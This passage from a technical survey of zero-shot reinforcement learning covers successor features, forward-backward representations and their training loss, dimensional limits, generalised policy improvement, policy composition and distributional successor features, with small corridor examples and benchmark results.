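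Distances on such a map are the same both ways, but travel times may not be. Stepping off a ledge, for example, is quicker than climbing back. Even when travel times are the same both ways, an exact map may not exist. On the 12-hour circle, 12 and 6 o'clock are six steps apart, and 3 and 9 are each three steps from both. An exact map would have to put both 3 and 9 at the midpoint between 12 and 6, but they are six steps apart. The method therefore relies on approximate maps, which *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* reports are good enough to produce useful behaviour.

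All these methods learn φ with one objective and ψ with another, so nothing ensures that the features suit the later stage. Simply training both with the successor-feature loss does not work, because φ = 0 and ψ = 0 give a perfect score. *TD-JEPA* (2025) trains them together by predicting features across time. In the simplified form that Di Ventura and colleagues describe, the loss is

‖ T(φ(s), a, z) − φ̄(s′) − γ T̄(φ̄(s′), a′, z) ‖²,

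where T is a predictor that comes to approximate the successor features of φ, and bars mark target copies. The all-zero solution still exists, so *TD-JEPA* adds measures to stabilise training. Its full version uses separate encoders for the current state and for the features to predict. Because a′ comes from π_z, the features reflect the futures of a whole family of policies. The guarantee of optimality still covers only weighted sums of the predicted features, and a feature can be easy to predict without being relevant to a future reward.

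### Which features are best

None of these criteria directly measures how well an agent will do on new tasks. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) optimises that performance directly, in a simplified setting where the agent receives a large penalty for departing from a reference policy. The new rewards are random and come from one of three families: independent noise at every state and action, a single goal, or several scattered goals with rewards of random size and sign.

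Under a large penalty, the loss from imperfect values is proportional to the average squared error in the advantages. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the reference policy's actions in the same state. The best features are therefore the reward patterns that produce the largest advantages for their size, and these are the same for all three families.

The corridor gives a small example of this calculation, with rewards on cells and a reference policy that moves left or right at random. Under a constant reward, every advantage is zero. When scaled to the same size, the reward (−1, 0, 1) produces squared advantages about seven times as large as (−1, 2, −1) does, so it is the best choice if there is room for only one feature. With both as features, the agent can solve every task in the corridor, because any reward is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant.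 Using two features that mark cells 1 and 3 instead would lose the reward in cell 2.

In deterministic environments with long horizons, the best features are again those that change slowly over time. Let Δ = I − γP, where P is the transition operator under the reference policy, and let a star denote the corresponding operator with time reversed. Ollivier's features are the eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* with the largest eigenvalues, while Laplacian features are the eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ* with the smallest. The two sets agree if every move is as common as its reverse, but they can differ when objects have momentum, since a moving body cannot reverse its velocity in one step. Ollivier suggests that Laplacian features work well because they are close to optimal.

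When the reward is random noise or a random single goal, the expected squared Bellman error of the Q-values depends only on the number of features, so it cannot help choose among feature sets of the same size. Successor features satisfy the Bellman equation exactly for the fitted reward, so the only error is the part of the reward that the features miss. These random rewards spread equally over all directions, so any d features miss the same amount on average.

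The analysis is narrow in scope because a strong penalty allows only about one small improvement on the reference policy. Features suited to such small changes may not suit tasks that require very different behaviour. Ollivier also provides no algorithm for learning the optimal features.

In *SUAF* (spectral universal advantage features), Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) provide an algorithm and change what the features compress. They split the advantage into an immediate part, which compares the rewards of the available actions, and a delayed part, which reflects what those actions lead to. The immediate part needs no prediction, so they compute it exactly and use features only for the delayed part. Among all approximations with k features, theirs has the smallest error in the delayed part, both on average over random rewards and in the worst case.

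In an environment with 104 states and four actions, the delayed part of the advantage has at most 103 independent patterns, while the full advantage can have 312. But if rewards depend only on the current state, the immediate part is zero and the split gives no reduction. The method predicts only the behaviour policy's future. With exact features, it guarantees a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy, but not the best policy. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it did not consistently outperform other features.

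### When the environment changes too

Successor features ordinarily apply to tasks that differ only in their rewards. Nikulski and colleagues also write the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known features, with weights p. Their network outputs a matrix τ instead of a vector, and the value becomes pᵀτw, so a new task can change both the dynamics weights p and the reward weights w. If the new dynamics differ from those used to learn τ, the formula applies the new probabilities only to the first step and the old ones afterwards. The bound on the resulting error grows with the cube of the effective horizon.

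One test of the method used a grid of three by four cells where the agent sometimes slips sideways. Training covered four combinations of slipperiness and step cost, and testing covered 620, with the correct weights supplied. The agent chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features trained on the same four combinations. A version trained only on changes in slipperiness had the largest value error of the four models, 0.263 against 0.063 for the full method, but it chose the optimal action in 91.3% of states, second only to the full method. Errors in the values don't change the agent's choice as long as the best action still ranks first. The test is very small, and the features were designed by hand.

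### Bases for behaviour instead of reward

Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proto Successor Measure*, place the restriction elsewhere. Instead of choosing features for rewards, they learn a set of building blocks for occupancies:

m^π(x | s, a) = Φ(s, a, x)ᵀy + b(s, a, x), up to normalisation.

The functions Φ and b are the same for every policy, and only the weights y change. Each policy's occupancy is therefore an affine combination, meaning a weighted sum of the functions in Φ plus the fixed term b. This can be exact because occupancies obey linear balance equations, which require the discounted time an agent spends in a state to equal its discounted arrivals there, after accounting for where it starts.

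In the corridor, the discounted time spent on each cell-action pair gives six numbers. The balance equations, one per cell, leave three of them free, so three weights describe every policy, including those that choose actions at random. For a new reward, the value is linear in these weights, so the best policy can be found with a linear programme that maximises the average reward while keeping every occupancy at or above zero. Without this constraint, the solution could include negative time in bad states, which is impossible.

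No feature has to match the reward, so a reward in cell 2 is not lost. The method instead limits which policies can be represented, because an exact description of the 104-state grid needs 312 weights and a shorter learned list covers only some of the possible policies. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that, in practice, the method replaces the strict condition with a penalty and averages over recorded transitions, so the result depends on the data. They add that it works this way only with discrete actions. With continuous actions, it becomes another way of learning φ for universal successor features.

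Learning the building blocks requires only evaluating sampled policies, without the maximisation used to train universal successor features. However, each new reward then requires a search. *Proto Successor Measure* points out that forward-backward representations instead tie each policy's code to the reward for which that policy is optimal, so the policy for a new reward can be obtained directly from that reward.

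## Forward-backward representations

Most successor-feature methods learn φ and ψ with separate objectives. A forward-backward (FB) representation is trained with a single objective, predicting occupancy, and the features emerge from that training. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the method, and humanoid control systems such as *CrossBFM* still build on it.

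### Splitting the occupancy into two vectors

Let M = m/(1−γ) be the occupancy without normalisation, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Let ρ be the distribution of states in the dataset. FB models the occupancy of a whole family of policies π_z as

M^{π_z}(s, a, dx) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(x) ρ(dx), with π_z(s) = argmax_a F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

The forward vector F describes where the agent goes after taking action a in state s and then following π_z. The backward vector B(x) describes how the agent reaches x. F, B(x) and the task vector z each have d numbers. The inner product of F and B(x) is large when the agent will visit x often relative to how common x is in the data. Only F depends on the policy, so the same backward vectors must work for every policy in the family.

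Suppose the corridor data contain each cell equally often, so ρ is 1/3 everywhere, and let B be (1, 0, 0) for cell 1, (0, 1, 0) for cell 2 and (0, 0, 1) for cell 3. F must then be three times M. Moving right from cell 1 and then following "always right" gives M = (0, 1, 9), so F = (0, 3, 27).

The example uses three numbers for three cells, so it doesn't compress anything. In practice, neural networks compute F and B, and d is much smaller than the number of states. Touati and colleagues used d = 50 for simulated walking robots and d = 100 for a maze.

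### From a reward to a policy

The value of π_z for a new reward r is the sum of r over M. Putting the factorisation into that sum gives

Q_r^{π_z}(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ E_ρ[ r(x)B(x) ] = F(s, a, z)ᵀ z_r, where z_r = E_ρ[ r(x)B(x) ].

The task vector z_r is the average of the recorded states' backward vectors, each multiplied by its state's reward. This formula can be used to evaluate every policy in the family zero-shot, because the policy's vector z need not equal z_r.

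For control, the agent uses the policy π_z with z = z_r. If the factorisation is exact, this policy's Q-values for the new reward are F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r. The policy is defined to choose the action that maximises this quantity, so it is greedy with respect to its own Q-values and therefore optimal, as in the proof for successor features. That proof required the reward to be a weighted sum of the features, but an exact FB representation works for any bounded reward because an exact occupancy gives the right value for each one.

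For the rewards (0, 4, 0), z_r is (0, 4/3, 0). Its dot product with the forward vector of "always right", (0, 3, 27), gives that policy's value, 4. The policy π_{z_r} moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2. Its forward vector is about (14.2, 15.8, 0), so its value is about 21.

To reach a single goal g, one can set z = B(g). Touati and Ollivier also subtracted multiples of the backward vectors of forbidden states, and added the vectors of two equally good goals to send the agent to the nearer one. FB can handle such combinations because F changes with z. Touati and Ollivier showed successful trajectories for these combined tasks but did not measure success rates.

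If the reward is given as scored examples that are not drawn from ρ, the average needs reweighting. Knowing in advance what rewards will depend on also helps. For the video game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave F the screen images but B only the character's position. The model then needs to predict only future positions, and it can still represent any reward that is a function of position, linear or not.

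### Deriving the training loss

Without normalisation, the Bellman equation for occupancy is M = P + γP^π M. Dividing by ρ turns it into a target for the product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(x):

P(x | s, a)/ρ(x) + γ E[ F̄(s′, a′, z)ᵀB̄(x) ], with a′ = π_z(s′).

Bars mark target copies, as before. The difference between the product and this target is the Bellman residual. FB minimises its square, averaged over recorded pairs (s, a) and over states x drawn independently from the data. The obstacle is the ratio P/ρ, since neither distribution is known. Expanding the square removes it. Write f for the product being trained, p for the ratio and g for the bootstrapped term:

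(f − p − g)² = (f − g)² − 2pf + (2pg + p²).

The last bracket contains nothing trainable, so one can drop it. In the middle term, averaging over x multiplies by ρ(x), which cancels the ρ(x) in the denominator of p. This leaves the average of f over the next states that follow (s, a), and each recorded s′ is a sample of these. The remaining term, (f − g)², contains an average over next states inside g. Using the single recorded s′ instead adds only the variance of the target, which does not depend on the networks being trained. The loss becomes

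L(F, B) = E[ ( F(s, a, z)ᵀB(x) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)ᵀB̄(x) )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ].

The squared term makes the prediction from (s, a) agree with the discounted prediction from the next state. The other term raises the prediction for the state the agent reached.

The move from cell 1 to cell 2 shows how the two balance. Under "always right", the agent never returns to cell 2, so the bootstrapped prediction for that cell is 0. A prediction of f for cell 2 contributes f²/3 − 2f to the loss. This contribution is smallest at f = 3, the correct value.

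The model can learn from every transition because every transition reaches some state. In a continuous space, an agent that learns from a reward of 1 at one exact goal state would almost never receive that reward. The loss also rules out the all-zero solution, which successor feature methods must guard against, because F = B = 0 would not satisfy the Bellman equation. However, FB does not constrain the predicted densities to be positive, so an imperfect model can predict that the agent spends negative time in a state.

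In practice, the independent states come from the same batch of transitions. Each pair (s, a) is combined with the next states of all the other transitions, so a batch of 1,024 gives over a million combinations. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) uses the same construction and gives F the discount factor as an input, so one model covers several horizons with the same B and policy network.

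### Normalising the backward vectors

The loss determines only the product of F and B. Doubling B and halving F changes no prediction, so the two could drift to very different scales. Touati and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes E_ρ[BBᵀ] towards the identity matrix I:

‖ E_ρ[BBᵀ] − I ‖² = E[ (B(x)ᵀB(x′))² − ‖B(x)‖² − ‖B(x′)‖² ] + constant,

where x and x′ are independent recorded states. The components of B then have a mean square of 1 and do not duplicate one another.

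The penalty also simplifies the link with successor features. Multiplying both sides of the factorisation by B(x)ᵀ and summing over x shows that, in general, F contains the successor features of E_ρ[BBᵀ]⁻¹B. When E_ρ[BBᵀ] is the identity, F contains the successor features of B itself.

Normalised backward vectors have an average squared length of d, which fits the usual practice of keeping z on a sphere of radius √d. The direction of z is enough to choose a policy, since the scale of a reward doesn't affect that choice. Computing the value requires using the original z_r in the final multiplication.

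Normalisation doesn't determine F and B uniquely. Applying the same rotation to both leaves their product and the normalisation penalty unchanged, but changes which reward each z represents.

### The full training loop

Each round of training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions (s, a, s′) and a task vector z for each.
2. Let the current policy network choose a′ in s′ for that z.
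3. Update F and B on the loss L and the normalisation penalty.
4. Update the policy network so that its action in s gives a higher F(s, a, z)ᵀz.
5. Move the target copies of F and B a small fraction of the way towards the current networks.

The policy network replaces the argmax, as it does for universal successor features with continuous actions. Touati and colleagues ran a million such rounds, each time moving the target networks 1% of the way toward the trained networks. They trained two forward networks and used the lower of the two predictions in the target, a common precaution against overestimated values.

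The choice of z in step 1 determines which tasks the agent is trained on. Half of the task vectors were random points on the sphere, and the other half were backward vectors of random recorded states. A state's backward vector corresponds to the task of reaching that state. Drawing more task vectors requires no additional data, because any transition can train any policy in the family.

For successor features, Touati and colleagues could train only the one number that the policy uses. FB needs the full loss to learn B, so they added a second loss for F(s, a, z)ᵀz alone:

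( F(s, a, z)ᵀz − B(s′)ᵀE_ρ[BBᵀ]⁻¹z − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)ᵀz )².

They found that it made only a modest difference.

### How many dimensions are enough?

An exact factorisation may need a very large d, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Touati and colleagues argue that a small d can represent long-run occupancy much better than one-step transitions. Fast patterns average out over many steps but hardly at all in one, the same effect that favours slow features. A one-step transition matrix is therefore close to the identity, which no low-rank matrix approximates well. Over a long horizon, a pattern that keeps a fraction 1−ε of its strength at each step has a total weight of about 1/ε, so a few slow patterns dominate.

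In the earlier random walk on a circle of 100 states, with γ = 0.99, the best 11-dimensional approximation of M captures 98% of the sum of its squared entries, compared with only 22% for the one-step matrix.

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact FB representation of a finite environment needs d to be at least |S×A|, the number of state-action pairs. They count occupancy from the current pair, so the occupancy matrix is (1−γ)(I − γP^π)⁻¹. This matrix is invertible and therefore has rank |S×A|, while the product of F and B has rank at most d. Touati and Ollivier had already shown that exact representations exist once d is large enough.

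The exact threshold depends on whether counting starts at the current state or the next one. Starting at the next state gives M = (I − γP^π)⁻¹P, which has the same rank as P, so the corridor needs three dimensions instead of six. In continuous spaces, however, an exact representation generally needs infinitely many dimensions under either convention, as Touati and colleagues acknowledge.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that below the threshold some rewards lead to arbitrarily large value errors. If d is too small, there is a reward that matters to the agent but has z_r = 0, just as successor features that marked only cells 1 and 3 could not represent a reward in cell 2. FB then estimates every value as 0. Scaling up the reward scales up the true values but leaves z_r at 0, so the error can grow without limit. A larger network with the same d would not help.

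If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), but it can come close. Suppose B contains only the 11 slowest patterns on the circle, and the reward rises and falls ten times around it, between −1 and 1. Then z_r = 0, yet an agent that steps back and forth at one of the peaks earns about 90, out of a maximum of 100 for any reward in this range.

Both results can be true because Touati and colleagues' argument concerns average accuracy over pairs of states, while the theorem concerns the worst reward. Here the model misses only 2% of the squared entries of M, but this reward depends entirely on the missing part. Which result matters more depends on the tasks people set. Broad tasks, such as moving towards a region, mostly involve slow patterns, while a task that rewards fine detail may not. The circle calculation is also easier than real training, because it approximates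 one policy's occupancy, whereas FB must use the same B for a whole family of policies.

Touati and Ollivier provide a guarantee for approximate representations, but it is informative only when the model is very accurate. If, for every starting state-action pair, the error in M/ρ averages at most ε over the data, the policy's return is at most 3ε·r_max/(1−γ) below optimal, where r_max is the largest absolute reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is informative only if ε is below 1/3. At γ = 0.99, M/ρ averages 100, so the model would have to be accurate to about a third of one percent.

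The failures seen in experiments are milder than the worst case. In Touati and Ollivier's four-room maze, 25 dimensions blurred the values around the goal, and the agent often stopped right next to the goal. The values were visibly sharper with 75 dimensions. But Zheng and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they tried 25 to 512 dimensions with their own variant of FB. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), d and the coverage of the data determine the quality of an FB in practice.

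### Policy and representation depend on each other

Even with enough dimensions, training still has to find the solution. For a fixed policy, every backup shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, because the model's predictions don't affect how the policy chooses the next action. In FB, the forward vectors F have to predict the occupancy of π_z, but π_z chooses the actions with the highest values under the current F. Updating F therefore changes the occupancy it has to predict.

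Zheng and colleagues prove that the FB backup is not a γ-contraction, using the freedom to rotate F and B. For example, swapping the first and third components of both vectors in the corridor model above gives a second model with identical occupancy predictions, so the distance between the two models is zero. But z = (0, 0, 1) stands for a reward in cell 3 in the original model and a reward in cell 1 in the swapped one, so in cell 2 the original policy goes right and the swapped policy goes left. After one backup, their predictions differ and the distance between them is positive, which is impossible under a contraction.

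The contraction fails even when B is fixed, so the problem is not only one of labelling. Suppose cells 1 and 3 both carry a reward of 1, so that going left or right from cell 2 is equally good. One model predicts 10.01 instead of 10 for the time spent in cell 1 after going left, and another predicts 9.99. The predictions differ by only 0.02, but the first model's policy goes left from cell 2 and the second's goes right. After a backup for the move from cell 1 to cell 2, the models' predicted occupancies are (9.009, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 9).

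However, the value for this task is almost the same in both models, 9.009 in one and 9 in the other. Ordinary Q-learning converges because switching actions in a near-tie barely changes the value.

The same reasoning shows that a backup can converge without being a contraction. If B is fixed as the three cell markers and F is a table that can fit its targets exactly for each z, then multiplying the backup by the reward that z represents and summing over cells gives the standard backup for optimal Q-values. That backup is a contraction, so the values F(s, a, z)ᵀz converge. If no state has an exact tie for the best action, the best action in each state eventually stops changing, and the rest of F then converges as it would for any fixed policy.

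This argument fails when B is learned too, because the reward that z represents keeps changing. Zheng and colleagues stress that their result rules out the standard proof but does not show that FB diverges. They leave convergence as an open problem and suggest other mathematical tools for it.

### A test with three states

Zheng and colleagues trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions. From the starting state, one action keeps the agent there, and the other two lead to separate absorbing states, which the agent never leaves. They set d to 9, the number of state-action pairs, and calculated the occupancy targets exactly instead of bootstrapping them, so neither too few dimensions nor bootstrapping can explain the errors.

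After 100,000 gradient steps, the squared error in the occupancy ratio M/ρ remained near 4 × 10⁻². Adding a constant to the reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged and transforms the values predictably. FB's values differed from those predicted by this rule with a squared error of about 10⁻⁴.

In the same test, one-step FB, a variant that models only the behaviour policy, reduced all the errors to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. However, it only had to fit a single fixed table for a policy that chooses actions at random. FB had to use a small neural network to fit a different table for every z, and these tables can change abruptly where the best action changes. Some of the gap may come from this harder fitting problem rather than the circular dependence. Training a network on a fixed family of policies, with z as an input, would separate the two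 explanations.

FB's absolute error is also modest. By Zheng and colleagues' formula, the 4 × 10⁻² is a sum over 81 entries, so the typical error is about 0.02 in ratios that average 1. Instead of always choosing the best action, they used a softmax, which picks better actions with higher probability, with different settings for training and evaluation. The policies in the test therefore differed from those F had learned to predict, which may have added to the error.

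FB still missed the exact solution when Zheng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the softmax setting and the form of the networks, when they used the bootstrapped loss, and when they moved to a five-state circle with random transitions. The experiment is good evidence that FB training can settle near a solution without reaching it, but weaker evidence about how much this harms an agent.

### One-step FB

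One-step FB breaks the circle by removing z from the forward vector and taking the next action from the data. This is the SARSA form of the update. With β for the behaviour policy, each round has four steps:

1. Draw recorded transitions with their next actions, (s, a, s′, a′), and random task vectors z.
2. Update F_β(s, a) and B_β(x) on the FB loss, using the recorded a′, together with the normalisation penalty.
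3. Update the policy network so that its action in s gives a higher F_β(s, a)ᵀz. For some datasets, an extra term keeps its actions close to the recorded ones.
4. Move the target copies of F_β and B_β a small fraction of the way towards the current networks.

The policy network still learns to act for every z, but its actions no longer affect the occupancy that F_β and B_β learn to predict. That occupancy is a fixed matrix, so with enough dimensions, its singular value decomposition gives an exact solution.

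For a new reward, z_r = E_ρ[ r(x)B_β(x) ] as before, and F_β(s, a)ᵀz_r is the value of taking action a and then following the behaviour policy. Choosing the action with the highest value is one step of policy improvement, so if the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy.

One-step FB loses FB's guarantee of optimality. Even with perfect training and complete data, it can miss a plan that needs several departures from the behaviour policy, as in the corridor with rewards (5, 0, 1). It also can't evaluate other policies zero-shot, because F_β describes only the behaviour policy. Zheng and colleagues accept these limits in return for more stable training, and their variant outscored FB in most of the benchmark domains they tried.

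*ABI* (2026) removes the policy network as well. It predicts the consequences of short sequences of actions under the recorded behaviour, then uses those predictions to choose among or adjust the actions that existing policies produce. Its performance depends partly on whether those policies produce useful actions for the new task.

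## Choosing actions for a new reward with a generative occupancy model

A generative occupancy model can be used to evaluate the policy it describes, but that policy may be useless for the new reward. Suppose the corridor's reward is 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the agent is in cell 3. An exact model of "always right" gives both actions a value of 0, because an agent that steps left once and then resumes "always right" never reaches cell 1. Going left and staying against the wall has a value of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Drawing more samples would not reveal this, because the model never generates futures in which the agent keeps going left.

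### Taking the best of several policies

With only one model, the agent can still use one-step policy improvement, taking the action with the highest value in each state. But here both actions have a value of zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

A second model solves the problem. Under "always left", going left from cell 3 is worth 9 and going right is worth 8.1. Generalised policy improvement (GPI), which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, values each action under every policy in a collection and takes the action with the highest value found:

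π(s) = argmax_a max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a).

The highest of the four values is 9, so the agent goes left.

If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the collection, from every state and action:

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(s, a).

To see why, suppose the agent uses the GPI rule for one step and then follows whichever policy gave the highest value. It does at least as well as it would by following any one policy in the collection from the start, because each policy's own next action was among the options. The same argument applies to each further step, so the result also holds when the agent always uses the rule. If the values have errors of up to ε, the agent falls short of the best policy in the collection by at most 2ε/(1−γ).

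The result can also be much better than the guarantee. For the rewards (0, 4, 0), following "always right" from cell 1 is worth 4 and following "always left" is worth 0. The GPI agent moves right into cell 2. Both actions there lead to a neighbouring cell, and from either neighbour the best-valued action leads back to cell 2. The agent therefore collects 4 on every other step, for a value of about 21, the most any policy can earn.

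### Searching among forward-backward policies

GPI needs a collection of policies, and a forward-backward representation supplies one for every task vector. Farebrother and colleagues trained an FB on the same 10 million exploratory transitions as in their accuracy tests. The flow model is the one they tested on a family of policies, with the task vector as the code for each policy. For a new reward, the agent does the following at every time step:

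1. Take the task vector z_r that FB assigns to the reward, and draw 255 others.
2. For each of the 256 policies, sample 128 future states from the flow model and average their rewards.
3. Take the action that the highest-valued policy would take.

This is a slightly reduced form of GPI because it considers only the action each policy would take, but the guarantee still holds for the value of each state. Since z_r is always a candidate, the agent would never do worse than FB's own choice if the values were exact.

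Over 22 tasks, the search improved on FB's own policy by about 30% or more on average, whether the other task vectors were random, close to z_r, or drawn as in FB's training. When Farebrother and colleagues ran the search with FB's own value estimates instead of the flow model's, it made the agent worse on average. The table gives average returns over 1,000-step episodes, with candidates close to z_r.

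| Domain | FB's own policy | GPI with FB's values | GPI with the TD²-CFM flow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 479 | 401 | 693 |
| Pointmass | 472 | 241 | 814 |
| Quadruped | 627 | 674 | 697 |
| Walker | 527 | 38 | 617 |

The gains varied a lot. On a Pointmass task with a distant goal, the return rose from 49 to 640, while on Walker's spinning task it fell slightly, from 338 to 313. Random candidates gave no improvement on Walker, scoring 518. The flow model's accuracy also mattered. On Cheetah, the value error for FB policies was 827 with TD-CFM and 230 with TD²-CFM, and searching with TD-CFM scored 426, less than FB without search.

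Searching with FB's values lowered the return in three of the four domains, most of all on Walker, where FB's own policy for standing scored 853 and the search scored 81. The policies were therefore usable, but FB's values were a poor way to compare them. To follow its own policy, FB only has to rank the actions in a state for one task vector, while the search has to compare the values of 256 policies for one reward. A compressed representation can be good enough for the ranking and still get the comparison badly wrong.

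Searching also makes errors more harmful, because the candidate with the highest estimate is often one whose value is overestimated. The flow model has this problem too. If 256 equally good policies had independent, normally distributed sampling errors, the highest estimate would typically be about 2.8 standard errors too high. But those errors are redrawn at every time step, while FB's errors are the same each time the agent returns to a state, so the agent can keep choosing the same bad policy for a whole episode.

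However, the flow search applies the reward function directly to each sampled state, whereas FB's values depend on the reward only through the 50 or 100 numbers in z_r. Some of FB's errors may therefore come from compressing the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the predicted occupancy.

We should describe this search as zero-shot evaluation followed by planning. It involves no training on the new reward, but each action requires 256 × 128 = 32,768 sampled states, or more than 300,000 network passes with ten solver steps per sample. Touati and colleagues exclude planning from their definition of zero-shot, and Farebrother and colleagues call the search planning. The search also fails the stricter instant-extraction standard. The distinction matters in practice for a robot that must choose an action many times a second.

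### Following one policy and then another

Some tasks require a sequence of policies. Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a room of three by three cells, with a reward of 1 in the top-right corner and again γ = 0.9. It has two policies, "always right" and "always up". Each ends in the wrong corner and is worth 0. GPI also gives every action a value of 0, because one step right followed by "always up" ends at the top of the middle column. Following "always right" to the wall and then "always up" is worth 7.29.

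Thakoor and colleagues showed in 2022 that separate occupancy models of the two policies are enough to value such a sequence, provided the agent switches between policies with a fixed probability at each step. They call this geometric policy composition. One samples a state Y from the first policy's model, then samples a state X from the second policy's model, starting from Y. The weights come from the coin-flip argument for chained predictions. If the first model has a discount of 0.8 and the task has a discount of 0.9, the two samples have equal weight, so

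value = [ 0.5 · E r(Y) + 0.5 · E r(X) ] / (1 − 0.9).

In the room, Y is the bottom-right corner with probability 0.8, and from there "always up" has an occupancy of 0.9 at the goal. The sequence's value is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 3.6. This is less than 7.29 because the agent switches at a random time, which is often too early or too late. But any positive value is enough for the agent to choose the right direction. An agent that repeats the comparison after every step reaches the goal in four moves and earns the full 7.29.

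*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother et al., 2026) applies the same idea to pretrained policies for simulated robots, using flow models to make the predictions. With 256 policies there are 65,536 sequences of two, so a planner can test only a small sample. In *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026) accept that combining local behaviours helps an agent generalise, but they want to avoid the extra generative model.

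Their alternative is to switch when the agent reaches a chosen subgoal w, instead of at a random time. Let M_s^π(x) be the expected discounted number of visits to x from state s under policy π, counting the current state and without normalisation. If the agent follows π_w until it reaches w and then follows π, its visits are

M_s^{π_w}(x) + [ M_s^{π_w}(w) / M_w^{π_w}(w) ] · ( M_w^π(x) − M_w^{π_w}(x) ).

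The bracket on the right replaces what π_w would have done after w with what π would do. The ratio discounts this replacement for the time it takes to reach w. This works because every visit to w happens at or after the first arrival, so the visits to w counted from s equal those counted from w, multiplied by the expected discount at first arrival.

In the room, let w be the bottom-right corner. Under "always right", the agent reaches w after two steps and stays, so the ratio is 8.1/10 = 0.81. Starting from w and following "always up", it makes 8.1 discounted visits to the goal. The sequence therefore has value 0.81 × 8.1 = 6.56, or 7.29 if counting starts from the next state. Switching at the subgoal thus removes the loss from switching at random.

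An FB can estimate all the quantities in this formula because they belong to ordinary occupancies. Stojanovic and Proutiere's method, FBπ-Switch, uses these quantities during pretraining to train a high-level policy that picks a subgoal for any task vector, while a low-level policy pursues the subgoal. For a new reward, the method needs only the task vector and does no search at test time, so it meets the definition of zero-shot control.

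They tested it on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk to a goal. The high-level policy raised the success rate from 70% to 87% in the medium maze, from 37% to 66% in the large one, and from 29% to 40% in a maze with teleporters. In the giant maze, the success rate was 1% with or without it. HIQL, a hierarchical method designed for reaching goals, did slightly better in all four mazes, at 93%, 73%, 42% and 5%.

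Adding a high-level policy to ordinary FB did little to improve success, which rose from 47% to 50% in the medium maze but fell from 21% to 20% in the large maze and from 25% to 13% in the maze with teleporters. The main problem seems to be that FB's low-level policy doesn't reach the subgoals reliably, not that the subgoals are bad. When Stojanovic and Proutiere kept FB's high-level policy but used the low-level policy from FBπ-Switch, success rose by 30% to 90% in relative terms.

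The working method also leaves out the part of the exact formula that subtracts the rewards π_w would collect after reaching w. Stojanovic and Proutiere found this part hard to learn. Without it, the objective can credit the agent with rewards from two incompatible futures, which should matter most when rewards are spread over many places. FBπ-Switch still had the best average return in mazes with several rewarded regions, although the version without a high-level policy also did well in the giant maze.

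### Choosing an outcome instead of a policy

An agent can also choose directly among the futures that the data make possible, without a collection of policies. Zhu, Wang and colleagues proposed such a model, called a DiSPO, in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (2024). One behaviour policy can lead to many different futures from the same state, and a DiSPO represents these futures separately instead of averaging over them as ordinary successor features do.

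For a single trajectory in a deterministic environment, the outcome is the discounted sum of features along the way, ψ = φ(s) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … . A diffusion model learns the distribution p(ψ | s) of outcomes from each state. A second diffusion model, the readout policy, learns which action leads to a given outcome. Both learn from single recorded transitions (s, a, s′):

1. Sample an outcome ψ′ from the current model at s′.
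2. Train the outcome model at s on the example ψ = φ(s) + γψ′.
3. Train the readout policy to output a when it receives s and this ψ.

Because the examples come from bootstrapping, an outcome ψ can combine parts of different trajectories. For a new reward, linear regression gives the feature weights w. The agent then looks for the outcome with the highest value wᵀψ among those with p(ψ | s) above a threshold. The readout policy supplies the action.

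Suppose the corridor's features mark the three cells and the recorded agent moved at random. From cell 3, always going left has the outcome (8.1, 0.9, 1), and always going right has (0, 0, 10). With the reward in cell 1, these outcomes are worth 8.1 and 0, so the agent picks the first, and the readout policy returns "left".

The threshold keeps the agent from choosing outcomes that the data do not support, but it can also rule out the best one. An agent acting at random rarely keeps going left for long, so the density near the best outcome is low. A simple way to search is to sample many outcomes and keep the best. Zhu and colleagues instead add w to the diffusion model's gradient at each denoising step, which pushes samples towards high rewards. Their method performed as well as sampling many outcomes and took much less time.

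Zhu and colleagues restrict the method to deterministic environments. In a random environment, a good outcome may be due to luck. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 5. An agent that looks for the best possible outcome would choose the first action, even though its average reward is only 1.

A DiSPO needs no further training for a new reward, and the computation it needs does not depend on how many policies are stored. It therefore comes closer to zero-shot control than the search over 256 FB policies, although it still optimises over outcomes at every step. Like other successor-feature methods, it requires rewards to be weighted sums of its features. To cover a broad range of rewards, Zhu and colleagues use random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the state variables.

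### Training a policy once rewards are available

The remaining methods train a new policy with the help of a pretrained occupancy model. In InFOM, the intention-conditioned flow model that Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, a fitted reward model and 16 sampled states give each recorded action a value Q_z(s, a) for a random intention z. Two steps turn these values into a policy:

1. Train a network Q(s, a), called a critic, to predict a high-end summary of the values over all intentions.
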